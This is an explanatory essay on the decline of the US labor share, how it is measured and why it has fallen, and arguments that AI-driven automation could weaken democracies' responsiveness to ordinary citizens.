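# Declining Labor Share and the Political Responsiveness of Democracies

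## The argument that links workers' income share to political influence

The labor share is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to people for what they own, such as shares, buildings, machines and patents. The US labor share is about 19 percent below its 1960 peak on the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, according to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026). On some measures it has also fallen in other rich countries. In separate research, political scientists have found that policy in several democracies follows the wishes of affluent citizens more closely than those of poorer ones.

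Some economists and AI researchers connect these findings, or at least offer reasoning that could connect them. They argue that governments and firms serve ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and will serve them less if that need shrinks, even where elections continue. On this view, the falling labor share and the lopsided policy record could be early signs of a process that artificial intelligence might complete.

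### Terms

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income or output that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The remainder is the capital share. If a country produces $100 of goods and its workers receive $60, the labor share is 60 percent.

Policy responsiveness is the degree to which a change in what citizens want makes a matching change in policy more likely. For example, a legislature is responsive if it becomes more likely to raise the minimum wage when support for an increase climbs from 40 to 60 percent. Policy congruence is the degree to which existing policies match what citizens want at one moment, whatever the cause. A country whose citizens like their free public schools has congruence on schooling, even if a king founded the schools a century ago without consulting the public. The difference matters because poorer citizens can get the policies they want simply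 because richer citizens want the same ones. Unequal responsiveness means that policy responds more to the preferences of some income groups than others, as when support among the rich raises a bill's chances and equal support among the poor has no effect.

Elite capture is control of public decisions by a wealthy or well-organized minority for its own benefit, as when a banking lobby writes the rules for supervising banks. Decoupling occurs when institutions depend less on ordinary people and therefore serve them less, even if elections continue. For example, a government that drew its revenue from a few highly automated firms could let schools and clinics decay without losing income.

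### The links

Put as a chain, the argument has these steps:

1. Technology and policy lower the share of income that goes to labor.
2. Workers lose bargaining power, organization (unions above all) and fiscal weight, meaning the state's reliance on taxes from their pay.
3. Policy answers workers less.
4. AI pushes the same process much further, perhaps until institutions hardly need human work at all.

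The argument requires workers to lose political leverage, but not to become poorer. If an economy doubles from $100 to $200 while the labor share drops from 60 to 50 percent, workers' income rises from $60 to $100. Owners' income rises from $40 to $100, so they draw level with workers in a contest where money buys influence. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) presents estimates suggesting that a technology that lowered the labor share would raise wages in all twelve industrialized economies it covers, but it warns of trouble for democratic governments if workers do not also own a good part of the capital.

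### Who makes the argument

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave a long-run historical version of the argument in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021). He observed that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. To explain the change, he borrowed a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this theory, elites resist democracy because they would have to live with policies that commoners choose, and they give way when they fear those policies less or fear revolt more.

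Industrialization gave elites less to fear from redistribution. Farmland is easy to divide among new owners, but splitting up a car factory would probably cut its output, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gain from an educated workforce, so they object less to tax-funded schools than landlords did. Industrialization also made popular anger riskier to ignore, through the growth of cities, mass armies and long supply chains.

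Garfinkel argues that complete automation would remove most of workers' political influence. Strikes and draft resistance would stop working if nobody needed workers or conscripts, and machines could put down protests. Ordinary people's schooling would no longer add to growth. A large class living on welfare would also have strong reasons to demand radical redistribution, which would give elites more to fear from elections.

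Assuming that people still exist and govern themselves in a thousand years, Garfinkel first gave an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller portion of them would live under democracy than today. He later cut that to 65 percent and described the number as mostly made up. He based the estimate more on how rare democracy has been in history than on the theory about labor. He also thought automation might help democracy, because very rich elites would feel less loss from sharing, and automated vote counting and law enforcement could protect democratic institutions from meddling. Readers objected that established democracies tend to last even when the conditions that produced them weaken. Garfinkel thought this was potentially important but doubted that it could sustain democracy for centuries.

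His mechanism also requires complete or nearly complete automation. Partial automation, he noted, often raises demand for workers in the jobs machines can't yet do, which is how average wages kept rising after the Industrial Revolution. So his essay gives little reason to expect political damage from the modest fall in the labor share so far. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review of why democracies emerged and endured, also puts large-scale automation of labor and the possible rise in inequality at the top of its list of threats.

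In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), Stephanie Bell of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit organization, and the economist Anton Korinek describe a feedback loop between inequality and weakened democracy. They argue that as AI lowers the value of human labor, income becomes more concentrated. The wealthy then gain influence over policy, while corruption, populism and public discontent grow. These changes weaken democracy, which then does less to rein in inequality, so inequality grows further.

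The damage such a loop does depends on its strength. Suppose, for illustration, that each rise in inequality harms democracy enough to cause a further rise half as large. An initial shock of 1 then grows to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which adds up to 2. If each further rise were as large as the one before, inequality would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn that a shock such as mass displacement of workers could speed up the loop and end in a new equilibrium with "a weakened voice for ordinary citizens". They add that the loop can also run the other way, since policies that strengthen democracy may reduce inequality.

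There is evidence for the half of the loop that runs from inequality to weaker democracy. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024), a large cross-national study, found that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes. This supports Bell and Korinek's argument more than the chain above, because income inequality can grow among workers while the labor share stays flat, and the erosion of democratic norms is a different outcome from a legislature that stops responding to poorer voters.

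Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the most general version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover by machines. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, while implicit alignment comes from the system's need for people. For example, a state that wants revenue has to keep its taxpayers productive, and a ruler who wants order has to keep the police willing to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more than people recognize, because "we have never seen its absence."

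The argument about the state is mostly fiscal and military. States funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure their citizens' representation, much as rentier states, funded by income such as oil revenue, can be less responsive. With automated police and armies, governments would no longer depend on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Democratic procedures might survive in form, with people still voting for their preferences while the important decisions are made elsewhere.

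Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Bell and Korinek about redistribution, though neither text dwells on the disagreement. If democracy weakens because incomes are unequal, taxing the winners and paying everyone else should repair much of the harm, and Bell and Korinek recommend distributing the gains from AI. But if democracy depends mainly on institutions needing people, the same payments could make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who live on state support no longer control the state's revenue, while the state gains economic leverage over them. A country could therefore have fairly equal incomes but politically weak citizens.

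The newest version of the argument is a mathematical model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026). In the model, workers can seize capital from its owners if enough of them revolt, and each worker decides whether to join based on a noisy signal of the regime's strength. Firms automate for profit and ignore the effect on unrest, so the labor share falls and a successful revolt becomes more likely. A government that represents capital owners can respond by limiting automation, paying for public goods that workers would lose in a revolt, or using repression.

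The choice between buying peace and repression depends on how their costs grow. The cost of buying peace rises with the level of automation, whereas repression takes a fixed proportion of output, mainly for security forces. So as capital accumulates, the government tends toward repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very costly. If the model starts in a democracy, capital owners eventually back a coup. The result is a theorem about a stylized economy, with no estimate of how close any real country is to such a switch. It also conflicts with a simple version of the argument, because in the model a lower labor share makes workers more dangerous to the regime, and they lose their voice through the regime's reaction.

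### Whether the recent fall counts as an early sign

The arguments in these texts don't depend on the labor share having already fallen, and Kulveit and colleagues write that labor's share of US GDP has "stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century", an observation they credit to the economist Nicholas Kaldor. They treat this as a sign of health because it suggests that the economy is still mostly people producing things for other people. Their figure comes from a different data series than the one that has fallen 19 percent.

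They do propose the labor share as one measure of disempowerment, along with a new measure of AI's own share of GDP, but their concern is a future fall, in which they expect AI to push the labor share toward zero. The claim that the decline since 1960 is the start of that fall needs separate evidence that the decline is real, that its causes made institutions less dependent on workers, and that policy became less responsive to those workers as it happened. Showing that policy favors the rich today would not be enough, since it may have favored them just as much when the labor share was at its peak.

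### Rival readings

Some people think the decoupling has begun. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that he worries the loss of this leverage "is already starting to happen." His main evidence is concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of US GDP, or roughly $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's stood near $700 billion when Amodei wrote. He adds that spending on data centers ties the interests of large technology companies to those of the government. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, similarly links AI's need for computing to concentrated capital and a stronger interest in regulatory capture. Both accounts describe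 elite capture well but are weaker evidence that the economy needs workers less than it used to.

A more skeptical reading is that policy has always been unequal and nothing new is happening. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) states that free and fair elections are compatible with great inequalities of power, wealth and influence, and that this coexistence is built into modern democratic states. If so, unequal responsiveness is a standing feature of democracy, and observing it today is not evidence of a trend. Only a record of responsiveness over several decades could distinguish this reading from the claim that decoupling has begun.

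Others doubt that ordinary voters have lost much influence. In simple models of majority rule, parties that stray too far from the middle lose, so the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion, gets the policy they want. Governments that answer to such voters can tax and spend to offset market outcomes. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Carles Boix (2021) suggests that AI may widen wage gaps and raise social tensions in advanced democracies, but that growth and the capacity of democratic governments to respond may soften those effects. On this view, democracies still serve their middle classes, and the labor share is a poor guide to who has influence.

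The last possibility is that AI would break with the past so sharply that historical data are of little use in predicting its effects. Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very damaging outcome. Garfinkel's distinction between partial and complete automation also supports this reading. If it is right, a century of stable democracy during partial automation is little reassurance about full automation, and a falling labor share is little evidence of danger. This reading is compatible with the others, because someone can believe that nothing has decoupled yet and still expect it to.

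### The questions that follow

1. How do statisticians measure the labor share, and how far has it fallen? If the choice of measure accounts for much of the fall, the chain loses its starting point.
2. Why has it fallen? Automation, global trade and the market power of large firms have different implications for how much institutions need workers.
3. Through which channels could a smaller share of income become less political influence?
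4. Whose preferences predict policy in the United States, and how often do the rich and the middle class disagree at all?
5. Does the same pattern hold in democracies with stronger unions and different rules on campaign money?
6. How do money and organization shape policy once officials are in office?
7. Do the labor share and responsiveness move together, over time or between countries?
8. What happened to citizens' influence in states that came to live on oil?
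9. How much of the answer to any of these carries over to an economy in which AI does most of the work?

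## How the labor share is measured and how far it has fallen

Statisticians calculate the labor share as

labor share = workers' compensation ÷ output (or income)

Compensation includes pay, benefits, and the payroll taxes that employers pay. Total output and total income should be equal, since whatever buyers spend on a country's output becomes somebody's income, but government statisticians estimate the two from different records and get slightly different answers. The bigger disagreements are about which income counts as pay and which parts of the economy belong in the total.

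### One economy, several labor shares

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, employees receive 50, self-employed people such as farmers, plumbers and shopkeepers earn 10, and owners of capital receive the other 40. Depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose over the year through wear and age, is 15.

Self-employed income is hard to divide between labor and capital because a plumber's earnings, for example, pay for both her work and her van, and no record separates the two. Depreciation is also a problem because standard output figures include it, even though money that only replaces worn-out machines makes nobody richer.

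| Treatment | Calculation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed income is all capital income | 50 ÷ 100 | 50.0% |
| Self-employed income is left out of the total | 50 ÷ 90 | 55.6% |
| Self-employed people earn employees' hourly pay and work 12 hours for every 100 that employees work | 56 ÷ 100 | 56.0% |
| Self-employed income is all labor income | 60 ÷ 100 | 60.0% |
| Employee pay is set against output net of depreciation | 50 ÷ 85 | 58.8% |
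| Employee and self-employed income is set against net output | 60 ÷ 85 | 70.6% |

The same economy can have a measured labor share of 50 or 71 percent, depending on how statisticians treat the disputed items. The choice makes little difference to whether the share has fallen, as long as the treatment is consistent and the disputed items stay the same size. If they grow or shrink, the measured trend can be misleading. For example, when farmers sell their farms and take factory jobs, the first measure in the table rises, although workers as a group may be getting no more than before.

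### The US record

The most quoted series covers nonfarm business, which produced about 76 percent of US GDP in 2025. It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't observe the labor income of the self-employed, so it assumes they earn the same hourly compensation as employees in their sector, as in the third row of the table.

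In this series, the labor share was roughly 65 percent in the early 1950s and about 64 percent at the start of 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports a share of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share therefore fell about one percentage point in the half century before 2000 and about eleven since. (The 19 percent fall since 1960 mentioned earlier is a proportion of the peak, equal to about 12 percentage points.) The price and cost indexes in the same release imply a share of about 56.5 percent in 2017, so roughly a third of the fall since 2000 occurred in the last nine years.

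A little algebra shows what has to happen for the share to fall. Compensation is hourly pay times hours, and the value of output is its price times its quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

labor share = (hourly pay ÷ price of output) ÷ productivity

where productivity is the quantity produced per hour. The share therefore falls whenever productivity grows faster than hourly pay measured in the prices of what workers produce. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5 percent and productivity 2.1 percent, so the labor cost of a unit of output rose 2.4 percent. The price of that unit rose 4.1 percent. The difference nearly matches the 1.6 percent drop in the labor share that FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, gives for the same year.

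Hourly pay still bought 1.0 percent more that year than the year before, and consumer prices rose more slowly than the prices of business output. The choice of price index also explains why a popular comparison overstates the fall in the labor share. Since the end of 2000, productivity has risen 66 percent and inflation-adjusted hourly pay only 25 percent, but the first figure is adjusted for output prices and the second for consumer prices. If both used the same prices, a labor share of 64 percent in 2000 would have dropped to about 48 percent by now, five points below the actual share.

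### Revisions and the record low

The 53.0 percent figure is preliminary and higher than the estimates for the previous quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9 percent in August, then lowered it to 52.8 percent in September. Both were record lows when published.

Then, on September 30, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis published its annual update of the national accounts, which revised pay and output back to 2021. The new data raised estimated growth in hourly pay from an annual rate of 2.1 percent to 5.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, and from 2.6 to 4.0 percent for the second. The November release doesn't state the revised labor share for the second quarter, but its indexes imply about 53.4 percent, up from the 52.8 percent reported earlier. Because of that revision, the third quarter is now the record low.

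| Quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Next estimate | After the annual update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Third | n/a | n/a | 53.0% |

The first-quarter estimates come from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and from a later release by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Revisions have changed single-quarter figures by up to about half a point, which is as large as the gaps between the recent record lows, so a newly reported record low means little by itself. The revisions are far too small to cast doubt on the eleven-point fall.

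The bureau scheduled its next revision of the third-quarter figures for December 8, 2026. Before then, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had already revised some of the underlying data, raising the growth of GDP in current dollars from an annual rate of 5.6 percent to 6.2 percent. Unless pay went up by a similar amount, that would lower the labor share by roughly another tenth of a point.

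### Pay as a share of all domestic income

A second official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is lower. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times that credits the figure to the Commerce Department. In the department's annual series, published in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), employee pay fell from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025.

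The two measures differ in both the numerator and the denominator. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government, nonprofits and housing. Including government raises the labor share, because national accountants record most of its output as staff pay. Including housing lowers it, because rent creates income for owners and very little for employees. The income-based measure also counts only employees' pay, as in the first row of the worked example, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate for the self-employed.

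That last difference affects the history a good deal. Employee pay peaked at about 58 percent of domestic income in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which it stays below half. In 1929 it was 49.5 percent, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), almost exactly what it is today. But far more Americans worked for themselves on farms and in shops in 1929, and the measure counts none of their earnings as pay. Some of the rise up to 1970 reflects people leaving self-employment, and self-employment can't explain today's low share in the same way. Workers as a whole probably received a larger share of income in 1929 than they do today, even though the two figures nearly match.

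The income-based series does not require an estimate of self-employed pay, and the nonfarm business series excludes owner-occupied housing. Both have fallen since 2021, so neither errors in estimating self-employed pay nor the inclusion of housing can alone explain the recent decline.

### How much of the US fall is an artifact

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the pay of the self-employed by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees. If their true hourly earnings drift away from those of employees, this assumption produces a trend of its own in the measured labor share. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) estimated that this method accounted for about a third of the decline in the published series over the previous quarter century. The other two thirds remained after they corrected for it.

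**Housing and depreciation.** Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) subtracts depreciation from capital's income in the G7 economies and finds that housing accounted for all of the long-run rise in capital's share since the late 1940s. Housing's contribution rose from about 3 percent of income in 1950 to nearly 10 percent. Outside housing, capital's share fell until the 1970s and has since recovered.

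Suppose that 8 of the 100 in the earlier example is rent, including the rent that statisticians impute to people who live in their own homes, and that nobody earns wages from it. Leaving housing out raises the employee share from 50 to 54.3 percent. If rents rise, the employee share for the whole economy falls even though nothing has changed between firms and their workers.

Rognlie's result is a serious problem for arguments that rely on whole-economy figures over seventy years. It matters less for the nonfarm business series, which excludes owner-occupied housing and has still fallen steeply, and his data end before the latest part of that fall. The result also bears on the political argument, because imputed rent goes largely to ordinary homeowners and is not cash they could donate to a campaign.

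**Intangible investment.** *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) makes the most radical correction. American statisticians used to treat spending on software, research and artistic works as a running cost, like electricity. In revisions starting in 1999, they reclassified it as investment and rewrote the historical figures to match. Unlike running costs, investment counts towards output, so the change raised measured output. The accounts assign all of the extra income to capital, which lowers the measured labor share.

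In the example economy, counting 5 of research spending as investment raises output from 100 to 105 while pay stays at 50, so the labor share falls from 50 to 47.6 percent. This effect has grown because firms now spend far more on intangibles than they did in 1950. Koh and colleagues found that it explains the entire decline. Under the old accounting, the US labor share has no trend over roughly ninety years, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' description of labor's share as remarkably stable.

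Whether to call that a correction is a matter of judgment. Software and patents earn money for their owners for years, so the old accounts were arguably wrong. But intangibles lose value quickly, and much of the extra income goes straight into replacing them, so gross figures exaggerate how much richer the owners have become. A measure net of depreciation would fix this. Better data can't settle whose income the spending is, because the two sides already agree on how much was spent.

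**Pass-through firms.** Many American businesses pay no corporate income tax and pass their profits to their owners, who pay personal income tax on them. Partners in law firms, medical practices and hedge funds often receive their income this way. If an owner takes 3 as profit instead of salary, the measured labor share in the example falls from 50 to 47 percent, even though the owner does the same work.

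*The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and colleagues, 2022) attributed about a third of the fall in the US corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to the shift toward pass-through businesses. This reasoning depends on the owners' profits being a reward for work. In 2019, the same economists found that profits at private firms fell by about three quarters after an owner retired or died young, as one would expect if the owner's skill and contacts produced most of them.

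This correction is less reassuring than the others for anyone worried about political influence, because it raises the labor share by adding the earnings of some of the richest people in the country. Labor income already includes executives' salaries, so a stable labor share could hide a large shift in income from ordinary workers to highly paid ones.

### What is left of it

The self-employment and pass-through corrections overlap, cover different years and apply to different series, so they can't simply be added up, but a rough estimate is possible. The labor share in the nonfarm business series fell about 7.5 points between 2000 and 2017. Assuming each correction removes a third of that fall, 2.5 points remain if they don't overlap and 5 points if they overlap completely. The share has fallen another 3.5 points since 2017, after the data in both studies end. If that recent fall is entirely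 real, 6 to 8.5 of the 11 points remain.

Profits have risen during the recent fall in the labor share. Domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. Profits are counted after depreciation, so growing wear and tear can't explain the increase. Intangibles might explain some of it, because when firms spend heavily on software and research, the accounts add that investment to profits at once and subtract the depreciation only over the following years. Under the accounting of Koh and colleagues, then, the labor share fell little or not at all before 2018, and the later fall is uncertain.

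### Other countries

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) argued in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* that the fall was worldwide. They looked only at corporations, which in principle have no self-employed owners whose income must be divided between labor and capital. The global corporate labor share fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012, to roughly 59 percent. It trended downward in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data.

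The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reported a similar decline in its 2012 *Employment Outlook*. The labor share in its median member country fell from 66.1 percent in the early 1990s to 61.7 percent in the late 2000s.

Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, showed that countries define the corporate sector differently. The US corporate sector contains no self-employed people and very little housing, while in other countries it includes many self-employed people and a good deal of residential property. Rising rents therefore lower the corporate labor share in those countries but barely affect it in the United States, and changes in self-employment also distort the other countries' figures. They found that, with housing and self-employment treated the same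 way in every country, the labor share fell markedly in the United States and stayed roughly stable in most other advanced economies.

Their finding undercuts the use of Karabarbounis and Neiman's data as evidence that workers in rich democracies generally lost ground to firms. It doesn't make the data wrong, and it has little bearing on the poorer countries in the larger sample. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, uses a broader measure, which covers countries at every income level and includes estimated earnings for the self-employed. Its May 2025 update of *World Employment and Social Outlook* shows the global share falling 0.6 points, from 53.0 percent in 2014 to 52.4 percent in 2024. By comparison, employee pay in the United States fell by 2.1 points as a share of domestic income in the four years after 2021.

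It is doubtful that the labor share has fallen in most rich democracies outside the United States. If policy in those countries favors the affluent, a falling labor share is probably not the reason.

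## Why the labor share has fallen

Corrections for self-employment and pass-through firms still leave roughly 6 to 8.5 points of the US decline since 2000 to explain. Economists have proposed many explanations. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) reports that a Google Scholar search found more than 12,000 works from the previous decade that mention both "labor share" and "decline", and concludes that economists still don't have a firm grip on the cause. The cause may matter more than the size for the political argument, because only some of the proposed explanations involve an economy that needs its workers less.

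### The task model of automation

Much of the recent work on automation uses a model from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018). Production consists of many tasks, such as welding a seam, checking an invoice or driving a van. The model orders these tasks from 0 to 1, starting with the easiest to automate. Machines do every task up to a point I, and workers do the rest. If I is 0.40, machines do 40 percent of the tasks.

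The simplest version assumes that the tasks combine in what economists call Cobb-Douglas form, which means that firms spend the same amount on every task, whatever it costs. If software halves the cost of checking an invoice, firms check twice as many invoices and spend as much on checking as before. Workers do a fraction 1 − I of the tasks, so they receive that fraction of the spending:

labor share = 1 − I

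If machines take over another 7 percent of the tasks, I rises from 0.40 to 0.47 and the labor share falls from 60 to 53 percent.

The average wage is a different quantity:

wage = labor share × output per worker

If the labor share falls from 60 to 53 percent, the average wage still rises if output per worker grows by more than about 13 percent. Suppose output per worker starts at 100, so the wage is 60. At the lower share, the wage exceeds 60 only if output per worker is above 60 ÷ 0.53, or about 113.

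Whether output grows that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers they replace. With a fixed workforce and a fixed stock of machines, and nothing else improving, the model gives

change in ln(output) = change in I × ln(cost of a worker doing the task ÷ cost of a machine doing it)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to the extra 7 percent of tasks.

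| Machine's cost on the newly automated tasks | Output per worker | Average wage | Owners' income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Half the worker's cost | 105 | 55.6 | 49.3 |
| A sixth of the worker's cost | 113.4 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| A tenth of the worker's cost | 117.5 | 62.3 | 55.2 |

Machines that are only somewhat cheaper than people lower the wage, at least until owners respond to their higher returns by building more machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so." Very cheap machines raise the wage, but owners still gain far more than workers do.

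The labor share can also recover in this model. If people invent tasks that only people can do at first, and these replace old automated tasks, the share of tasks that are automated falls. A stable labor share might therefore mean that automation has stopped, or that new tasks are appearing as fast as machines take over old ones.

### When a falling share raises wages

*Resolving the automation paradox* extends the break-even calculation to any competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all the machines and workers doubles output. Automation reduces the share of output that goes to workers, but it may also increase output. The paper proves that the average wage peaks at a labor share that depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, further automation raises the average wage.

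The paper estimates that the actual share is above the peak in all twelve countries it covers, which is the basis for the estimates mentioned earlier. For the United States, it calculates that a 1 percent fall in the labor share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent) raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent, and that the declining share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

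The theorem is more convincing than these numbers. In the fitted equation, the gain from a lower labor share depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could change the answer. Extending the US estimate to a fall in the labor share from 60 to 53 percent also implies a wage increase of about a third, far more than even the cheapest machines in the table above produce.

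Even if the estimates are right, they concern the average wage, and pay can fall in some sectors while the average rises. Because relatively few people own most of the capital, a lower labor share also means more inequality of income and wealth. In the best case, the paper suggests, workers would use some of their higher wages to buy stock and so receive part of the larger share of income that goes to capital. The result also assumes that innovation or investment lowered the labor share. If firms lowered it by using market power, the paper predicts that wages would fall.

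### The rival explanations

A single formula shows why these causes are hard to tell apart. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, derives an expression for the labor share that, in the Cobb-Douglas case, comes down to

labor share = (1 − I) ÷ (μ × θ)

Here μ is a firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit, and θ is the revenue that one more worker brings in divided by that worker's wage. Both equal 1 under perfect competition. National accounts would record the same fall in the labor share, from 60 to 53 percent, if I rose to 0.47, if firms started charging 13 percent above cost, or if workers started bringing in 13 percent more than firms pay them.

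**Cheaper machines.** Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long-run trends across countries and found that the labor share fell more where the price of investment goods, such as computers and machinery, fell faster relative to other prices. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, a measure of how readily firms swap one for the other. The relative price of investment goods fell about 25 percent worldwide, which in their model explains about half of the fall in the global labor share. They attributed the other half to rising markups.

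Cheaper capital lowers the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. If capital gets 10 percent cheaper and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14 percent more capital per worker and spend about 3 percent more on capital relative to labor. If the elasticity is 0.7, they use only about 8 percent more capital per worker, and relative spending on capital falls by about 3 percent, which would raise the labor share.

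Grossman and Oberfield point out that most studies have put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. They add that investment goods also got cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, while the labor share stayed stable. Karabarbounis replies that estimates from individual plants are weak evidence about the whole economy. Suppose one firm can use only machines and another only workers, so neither can substitute at all. If the machines improve and customers move to the automated firm, the economy still shifts from labor to capital.

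**Large firms and high markups.** The labor share can fall even if no firm changes the share of its output that it pays to workers. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that pay 70 percent of it to workers and half from firms that pay 40 percent. The industry's labor share is 55 percent. If the low-share firms grow to 60 percent of output, it drops to 52 percent.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor and colleagues, 2020) found that in US industries where sales became more concentrated in a few firms, the labor share fell more, and productivity and patenting grew faster. In the paper's model, the largest firms have lower labor shares because their customers are less sensitive to price, which lets them charge higher markups. Other researchers found that in US manufacturing, the labor share of the median plant rose between 1967 and 2012,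 while production moved to plants with low labor shares, which fell further as those plants grew.

In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Simcha Barkai (2020) estimated pure profit, the income left after paying workers and covering the cost of capital. He estimated that cost by multiplying the value of firms' capital by the return investors could have earned elsewhere, with an allowance for depreciation. He found that pure profit's share of output rose by 13.5 percentage points between 1984 and 2014, which implies that the average markup rose from 2 to 19 percent. Capital's share of output also fell, so by his account the share that workers lost went to profits rather than to capital.

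The estimate of rising profits depends heavily on interest rates, which spiked around 1980 and then declined for decades. That decline lowered the calculated cost of capital and so raised the leftover profit. Grossman and Oberfield relay the objection that the same method puts profits before the spike higher than they are now, which is hard to reconcile with growing monopoly. Income from software and other intangible capital missing from the accounts would also be counted as profit. Concentration does not necessarily indicate market power either, since large firms may gain customers by being more efficient.

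**Import competition.** Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) calculated how much more each US industry would have to produce to replace all imports. Between 1993 and 2010, the labor share tended to fall most in the industries where this number rose most, which suggests that firms moved their most labor-intensive work abroad.

Grossman and Oberfield treat the link between imports and falling labor shares as an association rather than a demonstrated cause, because conditions in US labor markets also affect how much an industry imports. A later study partly avoided this problem by using China's exports to other rich countries, and it found the same link. But Autor and colleagues found that labor shares did not fall more in the manufacturing industries most exposed to Chinese competition. Textbook trade theory also predicts that poorer countries will specialize in labor-intensive goods and see their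 labor shares rise, but Karabarbounis points out that the share has fallen in China, India and Mexico as well. He still regards the role of globalization as an open question.

**Weaker bargaining power.** The share of US private-sector workers in unions fell from about a third in the 1950s to about 6 percent by 2019. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) measured workers' rents, meaning their pay above what comparable workers earn elsewhere. The labor share was higher in states and industries where these rents were larger. Henry Farber and colleagues (2018) found a similar relationship between state labor shares and union membership since 1929. They strengthened the case that unions raised the labor share by studying two events that expanded unions for mostly political reasons, the 1935 law that protected union organizing and the wartime labor board of 1942.

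The decline of unions could have lowered the labor share by roughly 3 percentage points. If union members earn 20 percent more than similar nonunion workers, a drop in membership from a third of workers to 6 percent lowers average pay by about 5 percent. With output unchanged, that reduces a labor share of 60 percent to 57 percent. The true effect may be larger, because many nonunion firms used to match union pay. But the timing fits poorly, since most of the drop in membership came before 2000 and most of the fall in the nonfarm business series came afterward.

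The explanation based on weaker unions can also conflict with the one based on cheaper machines. If unions raise wages and firms then choose how many people to employ, unions raise the labor share only when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, but cheaper machines lower it only when that elasticity is above 1. Both explanations could still hold if unions affect the labor share in another way, such as by keeping machines out of the plant.

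Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible root cause, partly because the labor share has declined in 13 of the 16 largest economies. It probably didn't fall for unrelated reasons in countries as different as India, the United States, Korea and France. He also notes that it fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where the proportion of employees with bargaining rights stayed high. But this argument depends on the international data. If Gutiérrez and Piton are right that the labor share was roughly stable in most rich countries outside the United States, then American causes, including the weakness of American unions, are more likely. *Resolving the automation paradox* also finds that the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021 in the eleven other countries it covers.

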